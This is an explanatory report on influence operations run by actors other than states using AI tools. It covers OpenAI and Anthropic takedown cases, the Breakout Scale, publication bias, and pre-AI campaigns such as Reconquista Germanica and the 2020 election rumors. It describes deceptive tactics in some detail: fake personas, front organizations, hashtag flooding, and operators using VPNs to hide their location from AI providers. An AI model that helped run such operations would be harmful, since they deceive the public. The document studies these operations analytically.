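# AI-enabled influence operations by actors other than states

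## Influence operations and actors who are not states

An influence operation is an effort to sway public discourse by deception, usually by hiding who is behind it. Governments have run such operations for generations, and Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election turned them into a field of study with its own investigators and vocabulary. Much of the research still focuses on states. But companies, political movements, online communities and private individuals also run influence operations, for a cause or for money, and they can now use language models and video generators.

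Two cases from 2026 show how much these operations vary. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes a Russian operation that OpenAI named "Dark Clark". Lautman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that its operators hired researchers under a false name, paid them salaries, planted stories against Ukraine in the press and reported the results to their superiors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who earned about $1,500 a month from a single Facebook page of AI-made videos about British politics and told reporters he had no interest in news.

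An analyst who uses state operations as a model looks for a budget, a chain of command and a political aim. Dark Clark has all three, although OpenAI could not establish which organization ran it. The man in Pakistan has none of them. He has no superior whose orders might leak and no policy that sanctions might change. His videos succeed if they make money, whether or not they change British voters' minds. If they stopped making money, he would presumably find other work, but an analyst cannot safely assume that an intelligence service would move on in the same way.

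### The basic terms

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a hypothetical example that helps explain the basic terms. Someone creates a hundred social media accounts that look like ordinary citizens of a country and uses them all to push the same political view for a week. The invented identity behind each account is a persona, and operators now give personas AI-generated photographs and life stories. Accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are engage in coordinated inauthentic behavior, the usual reason platforms take down a network. Astroturfing means making an organized campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. Attribution means establishing who is behind the campaign, with a stated degree of confidence.

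Investigators often learn which country an influence operation came from but not who was behind it. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI judged that accounts promoting a supposed Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute, "very likely originated in Russia". The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and hid their location. The institute's website also called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", the kind of error produced by machine-translating the word for traffic light from a Slavic language. None of this evidence shows who employed or paid the operators. Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), in a Carnegie Endowment collection on investigating influence operations, warn that a wrong attribution can lead platforms to censor real people or governments to retaliate against the wrong state.

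Definitions of an influence operation differ mostly over intent. OpenAI's covers deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes, which fits the man in Pakistan poorly because he only wanted views. Anthropic's requires an intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence, which more easily fits a page that poses as British and shows invented speeches by the prime minister. There is a decent case for the narrower definition, because a category that includes all political clickbait is too broad to be useful. The case against it is that viewers see the same video whatever its maker intended.

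The European Union has its own term, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), defines it as a mostly legal pattern of behavior that threatens values, procedures and political processes, and that state or non-state actors carry out in a manipulative, intentional and coordinated way. Although the definition includes non-state actors, the analysis gives them much less attention than states. It profiles Russia and China and opens with a foreword calling state-sponsored operations the greatest threats.

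The EEAS attributed only 35% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 to Russia (29%) and China (6%). The other 65% is not a measure of non-state activity. The EEAS notes that both governments work through covert networks that complicate attribution, and its sample follows its own monitoring priorities. Because FIMI covers only foreign activity, it also excludes people who deceive fellow citizens on their own initiative.

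### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause a harm, why, by what steps, how likely the harm is, and how severe it would be. For influence operations, it needs five parts.

The actor may be a government, an organization, a group or one person. The aim is whatever the actor would count as success. Capability covers money, staff, skills and languages. AI adds to capability, and this uplift is how much more the actor can do with AI than with the best tools available without it. Opportunity is an outside circumstance the actor can use, such as a close election, an editor who accepts articles from strangers, or a platform that pays for views. Harm is the damage done to other people.

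States usually intend the harm their influence operations cause, so an analyst who works out what Russia wants has a fair idea of what damage to look for. A creator who posts for money wants advertising revenue and may have no opinion of the people his posts harm. In this case the posts harm British Muslims, of whom the creator has a favorable opinion, so a model that estimates harm from the creator's aim will give him a score of zero.

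A state-centered model can estimate the likelihood of an influence operation by considering a handful of known adversaries. For small actors, the likelihood depends on how many people find the work worth doing, and costs and payments affect that number more than anyone's strategy does.

### The stages of an operation

Security analysts use the term "kill chain" for the sequence of steps an attack requires. They separate the steps so that defenders can look for a countermeasure at each one. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) applied this approach to online operations generally in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*. Most of what happens in an influence operation falls into five stages: planning, production, accounts, distribution and effect. The Burke Institute campaign went through all five.

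In planning, the operators chose to work through a think tank with a street address in Israel and a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably. They copied most of the content. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT to produce promotional posts and comments, and told it to remove any sign that a Russian speaker was involved.

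The operators put the institute's logo on some accounts and posed as everyday users on others. One operator also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. The operators distributed content on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, partly by replying to real Substack users and asking them to follow the institute. Typical posts drew few views, while the Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. These figures describe reach, meaning how many real people see the content, and do not show whether it changed anyone's mind.

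Anthropic points out that an AI company may see the planning and writing of an influence operation before anything is public but loses sight of the operation once it goes live. It adds that a social media company usually notices only when the content is already circulating.

Small actors can also skip stages. A creator on a platform that recommends videos to strangers, and pays for the views, has little need for a hundred personas. Other actors buy existing accounts instead of building their own. In the Carnegie collection, Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes Twitter accounts that advertised Indonesian IT support and adult entertainment before suddenly switching to posts in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. Wallis and colleagues suspected that a proxy for the Chinese government had bought the accounts on the influence-for-hire market.

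### The Breakout Scale

Most takedown reports that rate an operation's spread use the Breakout Scale. The investigator Ben Nimmo introduced it in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* and developed it further in a chapter of the Carnegie collection, which supplies the examples below. Investigators rate an operation by how many communities have encountered its content and on how many platforms. A community is a group of like-minded people who share a news source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities.

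- Category One: one community on one platform. Bots that retweet only each other belong here. So does a hyperpartisan Facebook page with thousands of followers, provided its posts stay among people who already agree.
- Category Two: several platforms but one community, or several communities but one platform. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, typically without any response from real users.
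- Category Three: several platforms, with several communities sharing the content on each. The American conspiracy theories "Pizzagate" and "QAnon" both spent time here before the mainstream press covered them.
- Category Four: mainstream media repeat the content uncritically. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times illustrated a story about a backlash against Starbucks with two tweets, both from accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency.
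- Category Five: a celebrity or politician amplifies it. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiled leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online, and so lifted that operation from Category Two straight to Five.
- Category Six: it sets off a policy response or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. Pakistan's government once summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation called Indian Chronicles had run. Nimmo's later chapter is stricter about threats: generic ones no longer qualify, and the operation must show both the intent and the apparent ability to cause a real-world effect.

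Nimmo calls this a measure of potential impact, since an operation must be seen to succeed but can be widely seen and still fail. The categories also fit single moments better than long campaigns. The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage spent most of its time at Category Two, but it had a Category Five moment when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers, even though the rest of its work was weak. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale suits operations that seek virality but has limits for other kinds.

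The scale also has a problem with small, numerous actors, because investigators score each operation separately and the scale has no way to add the scores up. If three hundred unconnected pages push the same claim, each to its own loyal followers, they count as three hundred Category One operations. Their combined audience could easily exceed that of a Category Four operation that got into one newspaper.

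### Decentralized, amateur, profit-seeking

The term "non-state" means only that an actor is not a state. People tend to assume it also means that nobody is in command, the work is amateurish, or the motive is money. These properties are independent of each other and call for different responses.

A campaign is decentralized when many participants push the same message without a common command. The term describes the group rather than any one member. The man in Pakistan fully controlled his own page but worked in a trade that nobody controls. Decentralization does not require a profit motive. Hybrid CoE (2021), a European research center on hybrid threats, identified online communities as primary drivers of key disinformation campaigns, through a bottom-up spread that it called authentic and that involved real users who did not need to be paid.

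Operations run for profit can be well organized. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Hate for profit* traced anti-migrant content aimed at Britain to a cluster of Facebook pages run from Sri Lanka. The pages showed signs of coordination, and the people behind them sold online training in how to make money from political content. The institute found that their motives were commercial rather than ideological, but it still expected political consequences.

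"Amateur" is the least precise of the three words because it conflates having little skill with having little money. Anthropic describes one person in rural Bangladesh who used home-made software and 29 rotating Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 false headlines favoring the Awami League, a party out of power. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded any of this work. The operation was tiny in staff and, as far as anyone can tell, in budget, but it was not unskilled.

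States also hire firms and use volunteers, which makes their operations harder to distinguish from those of other actors. The Internet Research Agency, the standard example of a state operation, was a private enterprise that worked for the Russian government between 2013 and 2018, according to the University of Melbourne's *Understanding Mass Influence* (2023). Anthropic found a state-aligned "content factory" in Iran in which dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reporting under personas with no visible tie to those services.

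In some cases the client is unknown. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes activity from Russia that looked like the work of a marketing company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that an Iranian campaign, which placed almost 100 articles under false bylines, also appeared to OpenAI to be a commercial job for hire, by an actor the company could not identify.

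Whether a government directs an actor is a better test of whether it is a state actor than its legal form. A firm paid to spread a government's message acts for that government during the contract, but not when it later works for a mayoral candidate. Someone who repeats Kremlin talking points unprompted, because they get clicks, is acting alone. Investigators can often see the message but not the contract, so some cases will never be resolved.

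### Five kinds of actor

A diffuse actor is a person, firm, movement or crowd that acts without state direction. Five kinds appear repeatedly in the evidence, and they differ in who makes decisions, what resources they have and what they want.

| Kind | Who decides what to post | Skill and money | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators: people who post political content because it earns advertising or bonus payments | Each creator, guided by what the platform rewards | Often little of either; tutorials fill the gap | Income |
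| Firms: companies that sell covert influence work, or influence-as-a-service | Managers and the paying client | Professional staff and software | Fees for the firm, politics for the client |
| Lone operators: one person running a political campaign | That person | Little money; skill varies widely | Political, as far as the content shows |
| Movements: parties, exile groups and activist networks | Leaders in part, local members in part | Uneven, with much unpaid labor | Political |
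| Crowds: online communities without formal membership | Nobody | Little per person, a great deal in total | Belief, belonging or amusement |

Actors can move between these categories. A creator who starts charging for lessons is on the way to becoming a firm, and a lone operator who attracts imitators may end up with a crowd. AI also complicates the column on who decides. Anthropic found operations that kept their doctrine, banned words and approved sources in shared files, which the AI loaded at each session. The people producing content therefore never had to coordinate or even know one another. Such a group looks like a crowd from outside, although whoever wrote the files controls it.

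## What takedown reports count and what they miss

Most public knowledge about who runs influence operations comes from takedown reports, in which a company that has banned a set of accounts describes what they did and, if it can, names whoever was responsible. A common complaint is that these reports concentrate on states. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough cases to test this, and the result depends on how much evidence an analyst requires before attributing an operation to a state.

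### Twenty-nine cases, sorted by actor

OpenAI described 20 influence operations in seven publications between February 2025 and October 2026. The count includes every case the company treats as influence activity and excludes its scam, hacking and surveillance cases. Three appear in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), six in the June report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), and two in the October update of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Another four appear in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and two in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The last three are the Burke Institute campaign, Dark Clark and the Iranian campaign with false bylines, which OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines".

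Seventeen of the 20 came, or probably came, from Russia, China or Iran, so on that measure the complaint is fair. But OpenAI connected only two of the 17 to a government body. One involved a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the other involved a private Chinese technology company that was probably working for provincial governments. In 13 cases OpenAI could name a country, and sometimes a brand or a network of channels, but not a government employer or client.

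| Who was behind the operation, as far as the publisher could tell | OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A government, its state media or its contractor | 2 | 4 |
| Someone in Russia, China or Iran, with no government body identified | 13 | 0 |
| A company or other for-hire actor, with no government client established | 5 | 2 |
| One person | 0 | 2 |
| A political movement | 0 | 1 |
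| A creator posting for advertising money | 0 | 0 |
| An online crowd | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 9 |

Classifying all 13 cases in the second row as "state" would be a guess based on language, subject matter and location, though it may well be right for most of them. In one of the 13, which OpenAI named "Sneer Review", a user told ChatGPT that they worked for China's Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence for this. In another, "No Bell", the user passed on Russian-language edits from a manager, but OpenAI could not tell who the manager worked for. The Burke Institute disputes the description of its work altogether. According to Fortune (2026), it rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank, although one person listed as an author did not know the site was using her name and some of its listed experts had died before it was founded.

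Stop News, the Russian activity that looked like a marketing company's work, is a reason for caution. It praised Russia's role in Africa and attacked Ukraine, as a state operation would. OpenAI suspected a commercial operator because the same accounts also wrote advertisements, including some for unlicensed online gambling. If the operators had kept their gambling clients on a separate account, the case would probably be in the second row with the others.

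Anthropic attributed four of its nine cases to governments or state media and five to other actors (two firms, two individuals and an exile movement). So the complaint doesn't hold for Anthropic, at least by number of cases. But the nine aren't a random sample, because Anthropic chose them as the "most notable and novel" it had found. A company that selects for novelty may favor variety over more cases of a familiar kind, such as Russian comment networks.

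None of the 29 cases, from either company, is about a person who posts political content for advertising revenue or about a crowd (see the bottom rows of the table). The criticism that takedown reports concentrate on organizations and on people with a political message would therefore apply to both companies.

The EU's figures have a gap of similar size. The EEAS attributed about 350 incidents, 65% of the total, to neither Russia nor China. OpenAI's unresolved cases have a probable country, but many of these may not. Other governments could have run some of them and private actors others, so the share of all incidents run by diffuse actors could be anywhere from zero to 65%.

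### What the state cases look like

OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the highest impact rating of any case in the table. The operation is named after Mia Clark, the invented head of a front organization called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did that research in good faith. OpenAI concluded from internal reports about wage scales, hiring and firing that the Russian group probably controlled the center.

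The group also made fake audio. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) describes a clip from the May protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to shut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny. CyberScoop presents such denials and fact-checks as the grounds for the high rating. They are better evidence of reach than view counts, which an operator can inflate.

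OpenAI noticed that Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the mercenary Wagner Group, far more often than about any other Russian organization, which is a clue to who ran the operation. Anthropic linked a different operation directly to Politology. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station Wagner created in 2017. The operator also had Claude score the staff's articles, recommend whom to dismiss, and draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily on FM radio and local news outlets picked it up.

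The four people in Anthropic's second Russian case had even less need to find an audience. They used Claude as a sub-editor for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT, which are state outlets with established channels. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. Anthropic gave this case no Breakout category. It matched some of Claude's text to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and some to copy that RT had broadcast, but could not say what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

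In the Iranian case, three accounts belonged to people working in or for named propaganda institutions. They used Claude mostly for paperwork, such as doctrine manuals, project portfolios and plans for ministries. During the war with the United States and Israel in 2026, they also attributed false claims to American research institutes, including Brookings and RAND. Anthropic rated the case Category Three.

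The fourth case, from the United Arab Emirates, is the most useful for comparison with small actors because a single person ran the account. That person managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, built a front charity that copied a real Swiss organization, and wrote testimony about Sudan for two speakers to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Anthropic attributed the operation to UAE officials with high confidence, partly because a file of standing instructions named senior officials as the work's intended recipients. Without that file, an investigator might have mistaken the operator for a consultant hostile to the Muslim Brotherhood. Anthropic rated this case Category Three as well.

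Bogus Bylines is difficult to classify as a commercial or state operation. Its operators invented at least seven journalists who wrote about the war between the United States and Iran, and roughly a dozen small and medium outlets published their articles. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Four even though the articles often drew little reaction. If Iran's government paid for the work, it was a state operation. The table lists it as commercial because OpenAI saw signs of a for-hire business but no evidence of who the client was.

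In Anthropic's set, state operations reached further than the others. The three state cases with ratings scored three or four, and the other five scored between one and three. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content. OpenAI's cases don't show the same advantage for states. Four of them reached Category Four or Five, and two of those involved for-hire actors. One, "Trolling Stone", defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically got single-digit engagement, but regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles, which put it at the low end of Category Four.

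In all four cases, the operation got material past an editor. A government can use a radio station it owns, but other actors have to deceive someone who works at one. With so few cases, this is only a pattern, and ratings can change. For example, OpenAI lowered Stop News from Category Three to Category Two after French investigators and others showed that its "partnerships" with British websites were probably fictional.

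### Why some operations get written up

OpenAI's stated aim for its reports is to help people prepare for how China "or other authoritarian regimes" might use AI against the United States and its allies, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). The June 2026 report describes the task as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". A program with that purpose is unlikely to produce a balanced sample of everyone who deceives the public.

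The companies' access rules probably have the same effect. OpenAI does not allow use of ChatGPT from Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so an operator in one of those countries breaks a rule just by using the service. Using a VPN to hide the location gives investigators another sign to notice. A creator in a permitted country who asks for video scripts is an ordinary customer. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on what the user does next. Most of what small political content businesses ask for presumably falls in that zone.

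A link to a government also makes a weak operation worth reporting. OpenAI devoted its June 2026 report to two Chinese campaigns that it rated Category One, with little or no observable engagement on most posts. It argued that they mattered because of what they revealed about Chinese intentions. One campaign blamed data centers for high electricity prices, and the other was connected to accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data, so OpenAI had a commercial interest in the subject as well as a public one. An equally long report about a Category One operation by a private individual seems unlikely. A state connection isn't always required, though, since Anthropic published a Category One case about a one-person operation in Kenya with no government behind it.

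Investigators also find operations that other investigators are already following. Leads from Meta started two of OpenAI's 20 cases, No Bell and a Chinese operation called "Uncle Spam" that Meta had first described in 2022. A tip from a project called All Eyes on Wagner started Anthropic's investigation in Bangui, and one from OpenAI led to the Kenyan case. Known state operations have years of published indicators and people whose job is to watch for their return. The 29 cases are therefore also not independent, because once one publisher takes an interest in a subject, others soon do too.

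Definitions keep creators out of reports on influence operations at an earlier stage. Platforms usually take down networks for coordinated inauthentic behavior, but someone running a single page isn't coordinating with anyone. If a platform acts against that page, it will probably use its rules on spam or on who may earn money. Such removals tend to be reported only as part of a total, with no description of the narrative or the person responsible. AI companies have a similar difficulty, since a creator who only wants views doesn't fit OpenAI's definition of an influence operation well.

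Outsiders might fill the gap, but they can see less than they used to. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow public Facebook pages. Researchers can still study state operations, because intelligence agencies and specialist firms also look for them. But only someone who can search across a few hundred unconnected pages can see that they all repeat the same invented story.

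Takedown reports also miss state operations. The OpenAI user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". Those status reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local machines. ChatGPT had refused to help plan one campaign, against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, which apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI learned of what may be the largest operation in its series because this user wanted help with editing, which is a reason to doubt that takedown reports catch most state activity.

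### How uneven publication distorts the count

An invented example shows how much these filters could matter. Suppose diffuse actors run 900 operations in a year and states run 100. If investigators publish 1% of the diffuse operations and 30% of the state ones, there will be nine published diffuse cases and 30 published state cases. Diffuse actors would be behind 90% of all operations but only 23% of the published cases (9 ÷ 39).

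The same calculation works with any numbers:

published diffuse-to-state ratio = true diffuse-to-state ratio × (diffuse publication rate ÷ state publication rate)

In this example, diffuse operations outnumber the others 9 to 1 but are one-thirtieth as likely to be published, so the published ratio is 0.3 to 1. The result depends heavily on the publication rates. If investigators published 5% of diffuse operations instead of 1%, they would publish 45 of them, and diffuse actors would account for 60% of all published cases.

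All four inputs are made up. The example also assumes that every operation clearly belongs to one type, which was not true of 13 of OpenAI's 20 cases. It assumes that people agree on what a single operation is, although 300 pages repeating one story could be one operation or 300. It counts every operation equally, so a page with 50 followers counts as much as Dark Clark. It also treats the publication rates as exact, although chance would matter with numbers this small. The expected nine published diffuse cases could easily be six or 12, which would change their published share to 17% or 29% if the state cases stayed at 30.

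The larger problem is that nobody can work out the true share of operations run by diffuse actors from the published share without knowing the publication rates. A published share of 23% is equally consistent with diffuse actors running 90% of operations while investigators mostly ignore them, and with diffuse actors running 23% while investigators treat all actors alike. Anthropic published five diffuse cases and four state cases. The true diffuse share would be 56% if it published both kinds at the same rate, and 97% if it published diffuse cases at one-thirtieth of the state rate. To choose between those figures, an analyst would need to know how many influence operations of each kind Anthropic found but did not publish.

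## Volunteer and amateur campaigns before generative AI

None of the 29 takedown cases involved an online crowd, but journalists and academics had studied several crowds before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An early one was Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of the Big Lie* links it to the later false claims about the 2020 US election. The campaigns below are better documented and range from one organized on a chat server with military ranks to a prank that teenagers shared on TikTok.

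### Reconquista Germanica

Shortly before Germany's federal election in September 2017, a YouTuber who went by Nikolai Alexander invited his 33,000 subscribers to Reconquista Germanica, a server on the chat app Discord. Its moderators regularly told newcomers that the main goal was to support the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), BuzzFeed News reported in *A German YouTuber Tried To Make His Far-Right Hashtag Go Viral*. The server had almost 500 members the day after it opened and about 5,000 on the eve of the vote, according to *Hate at the Push of a Button* (Kreißel, Ebner and colleagues, 2020), which draws on six months of research in German far-right forums and chat groups.

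Leaders chose the target, time and hashtag, and passed tasks down a chain of command. Alexander called himself commander-in-chief, and members held ranks with names from Nazi Germany, the lowest being "Probationary Battalion". Members sometimes buried a single post under memes and hostile comments, and sometimes flooded an opposing hashtag, such as #refugeeswelcome, to drive away its usual users. They took images from a shared database. Users of the anonymous forum 4chan had already built a similar one, according to BuzzFeed News.

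Fifteen days before the election, seven of the activists' hashtags were among the top 20 on German Twitter. DW reported that the group also got hashtags trending around the television debate between Angela Merkel and her challenger, Martin Schulz. BuzzFeed News, however, called Alexander's debate-night campaign a huge flop. DFRLab's *#BotSpot* (2017) describes a similar far-right attack on the magazine Der Spiegel, which a small core of accounts and many bots got trending but which didn't spread widely. These reports can all be true, because a few thousand people posting at the same moment can push a hashtag onto a trending list without persuading anyone outside the group. None of the reports shows that the campaign won the AfD any votes.

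AfD politicians gave the wider network's later campaigns a larger audience. In January 2018, far-right groups attacked a children's channel over a documentary about a German girl and a Syrian refugee, and the AfD leader Alice Weidel used their hashtag. Kreißel and colleagues accept that some of this overlap may have been accidental, since the party and the activists cared about the same subjects.

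Discord closed the server in February 2018, when it had more than 7,000 members. The organizers already had a code name for rebuilding it. By the end of April, the replacement had well over 10,000 members.

### Election-fraud rumors in 2020

Nobody commanded the crowd that spread false claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Kate Starbird, a University of Washington professor who studies online rumors, calls what happened participatory disinformation. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024) defines this as a process in which audiences, whether or not they realize it, work with influencers and political elites to create and spread disinformation. It works as a loop:

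1. Prominent figures set a frame, which is an expectation that guides how people interpret what they see. Donald Trump said for months that the election would be rigged, and his campaign asked supporters to join an "Army for Trump" and report problems at the polls.
2. Ordinary people look for problems and find something that seems to fit, such as a photograph or a bad experience at a polling place.
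3. They bring it to the attention of larger accounts, often by tagging them, and influencers pass it upward.
4. Prominent figures amplify it. The frame now appears to have evidence behind it, and more people start looking.

The rumor known as SharpieGate went through every step. On election day, some voters noticed that the felt-tip pens at their polling places bled through the ballot paper. This rarely caused a machine to reject a ballot, and officials had other ways to count rejected ballots. One worried voter in Chicago tweeted about it early that morning and got no response. In Arizona, an activist posted a Facebook video in which a woman claimed that officials were invalidating people's votes by forcing them to use the pens.

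After Fox News projected that Joe Biden had won Arizona, worry about the pens turned into an accusation when an Arizona woman with few followers tweeted that officials had handed them out to cancel votes. She tagged the White House press secretary and the chair of the state Republican Party, and other users retweeted her almost 9,000 times. The next day Matt Schlapp, a veteran conservative operative, told his much larger audience that the pens were apparently invalidating ballots in Republican precincts. Two of Trump's sons helped spread Schlapp's post, and Twitter users posted more than 80,000 tweets about the rumor in an hour and a half.

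The Arizona woman seems to have believed what she wrote. A few hours later, she read a correction on a local news site and deleted her tweets, but by then the rumor was spreading without them.

A second rumor, MaidenGate, began a week after the election, when a woman with 86,000 followers said someone had stolen her mother's vote. She asked her followers to check whether they were still registered under a maiden name and reposted the replies that fit her theory. Organizers of the "Stop the Steal" movement then wrote a shared document explaining how to file a complaint. No evidence of such fraud emerged, but the claim appeared in more than 140,000 tweets.

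Platforms and fact-checkers could slow a single rumor. Interest in SharpieGate fell as large news outlets debunked it, then surged again when the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo listed it alongside three other complaints. Twitter suspended the woman behind MaidenGate within a day, after she had gained nearly 30,000 followers, and the movement turned to other theories. A ban on one platform also left the others open. Facebook announced in October 2020 that it would remove all accounts, groups and pages tied to the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to Axios' *Facebook removes inauthentic campaign linked to Turning Point USA* (2020), but a month later QAnon accounts on Twitter were helping to spread SharpieGate.

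Almost a year after the 2020 election, more than a third of Americans still thought Trump had won, according to GeekWire (2021). The crowd was not solely responsible for that belief, since Trump was making the same claim to a far larger audience. These rumors are also well documented because they went viral, and the typical participant is probably closer to the Chicago voter whose tweet got no response.

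### The Tulsa rally

In June 2020, opponents of Trump used TikTok, Instagram and Twitter to urge people to reserve free tickets for his rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stay home. Many were teenagers or fans of Korean pop music, who already had large online networks. The task took minutes and needed no supervision. According to the South China Morning Post's *Did K-pop fans and TikTok teens sabotage Trump’s Tulsa rally with ‘no-shows’?*, some participants signed up with fake names or throwaway email accounts. Others danced to the "Macarena" in front of screenshots of their registrations, which prompted viewers to copy them.

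The Trump campaign said it had received more than a million ticket requests for its Tulsa rally. Lorenz, Browning and Frenkel (2020) report in *TikTok Teens and K-Pop Stans Say They Sank Trump Rally* that about 6,200 people came to the 19,000-seat arena and that the campaign canceled outdoor events planned for the overflow. The pranksters claimed victory, but they probably did not keep anyone out. CBS News' *How TikTok users trolled the Trump campaign into expecting a Tulsa rally* notes that admission was first come, first served, so anyone who wanted an empty seat could have had one. The prank more likely raised the campaign's expectations and made an ordinary disappointment look like a humiliation.

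Nobody stopped the prank, and it ended with the rally. Fans tried to repeat it for a rally in New Hampshire three weeks later, according to Wellesley College's *K-pop “Stans,” Long Famous for Obsessive Online Music Fandom* (2020).

### Site owners in Macedonia and teenagers in Arizona

Some amateurs worked for money. In 2016 at least 100 pro-Trump websites were registered in the Macedonian town of Veles, many of them full of invented news, according to Subramanian. Their owners earned advertising money from American readers, much as creators of AI-made videos do now. For *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, Hughes and Waismel-Manor interviewed three operators, who each reported making about €1,000 a month on the side in a town where the average monthly wage was $380.

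No one assigned them stories. Many had taken a course from a local marketing teacher, Mirko Ceselkoski, who taught students to copy successful Facebook pages and spend a few dollars testing which headlines drew the most clicks. His students tried attacking both candidates and found that attacks on Hillary Clinton paid better. Several barely spoke English, so they copied articles from American sites.

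OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018) found that partisan American writers were also involved, including a Republican candidate for Nevada's State Assembly. The industry was therefore not purely a teenage money-making scheme, although the operators insisted that profit was their only goal. It also continued after the election. When Hughes asked for interviews in Veles in May 2018, someone demanded €5,000 to replace the business if the publicity got a page shut down.

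In 2020, teenagers in Arizona posted messages for Turning Point Action, a conservative youth organization, through a marketing firm called Rally Forge. They earned an hourly wage, and the post that drew the most engagement each day won a bonus, according to Fronteras Desk's *Washington Post Investigation Finds Turning Point USA Hired Arizona Teens*. Many of the messages were identical, and some made false claims about COVID-19 and electoral fraud.

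After the Washington Post exposed the scheme, Facebook removed 202 accounts and banned Rally Forge. DFRLab's *In the United States, the threat of election disinfo is mostly home-grown* (2020) argued that the firm had reached hundreds of thousands of people, while platforms had removed recent Russian and Iranian operations before they reached more than a few hundred Americans. The comparison probably overstates the fake accounts' reach, because much of Rally Forge's following belonged to a few large pages that posted partisan or pro-hunting memes. One of these pages, "I Love My Country", had its most popular posts in 2016, two years before the firm apparently began using fake accounts. The fake accounts' comments drew little response, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reply-Guys Go Hunting* (2020).

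### Which tasks took the most work

No one recorded the hours that went into these campaigns, so any ranking of tasks by how much labor they took has to rely on indirect evidence, such as what organizers paid for and where they struggled.

Recruiting was slow unless someone had already gathered an audience. Even with 33,000 subscribers, Alexander had only about 1,500 people on his server when BuzzFeed News reported on it. The Tulsa prank spread quickly because K-pop fans were already used to acting together. The woman behind MaidenGate had 345 Twitter followers at the start of the pandemic and spent months posting about other controversies before she had enough followers to start a rumor of her own.

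Volunteers did little original writing. In September 2020, a false story about ballots in a California dumpster drew 45,000 tweets in about 36 hours, three-quarters of which repeated one man's post or linked to one website's article. Reusing stock plots also saves effort, and *New Election, Same Old Story* (2026) describes recurring tropes as a grammar for election rumors. Writing cost Rally Forge more because it paid by the hour, but it still produced identical messages, which made the coordination easy to see.

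Translation was a problem mainly for people targeting another country. The site owners in Veles avoided it by copying, so they could publish only stories that Americans had already written or lightly altered versions of them. The German activists and the American rumor-spreaders mostly addressed people who spoke their own language.

Anyone using fake accounts had to work constantly to keep them active. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2020) reports that Facebook's automated systems removed most of Rally Forge's fake accounts. The operators probably switched to slight variations of their own names for that reason. Rally Forge also reused old accounts. One persona was a democratic socialist who opposed gun rights until mid-2019, when he began to praise trophy hunting for another client. By June 2020 the firm was using AI-generated faces as profile pictures, so AI had begun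 to help maintain fake accounts before language models could do much of the writing.

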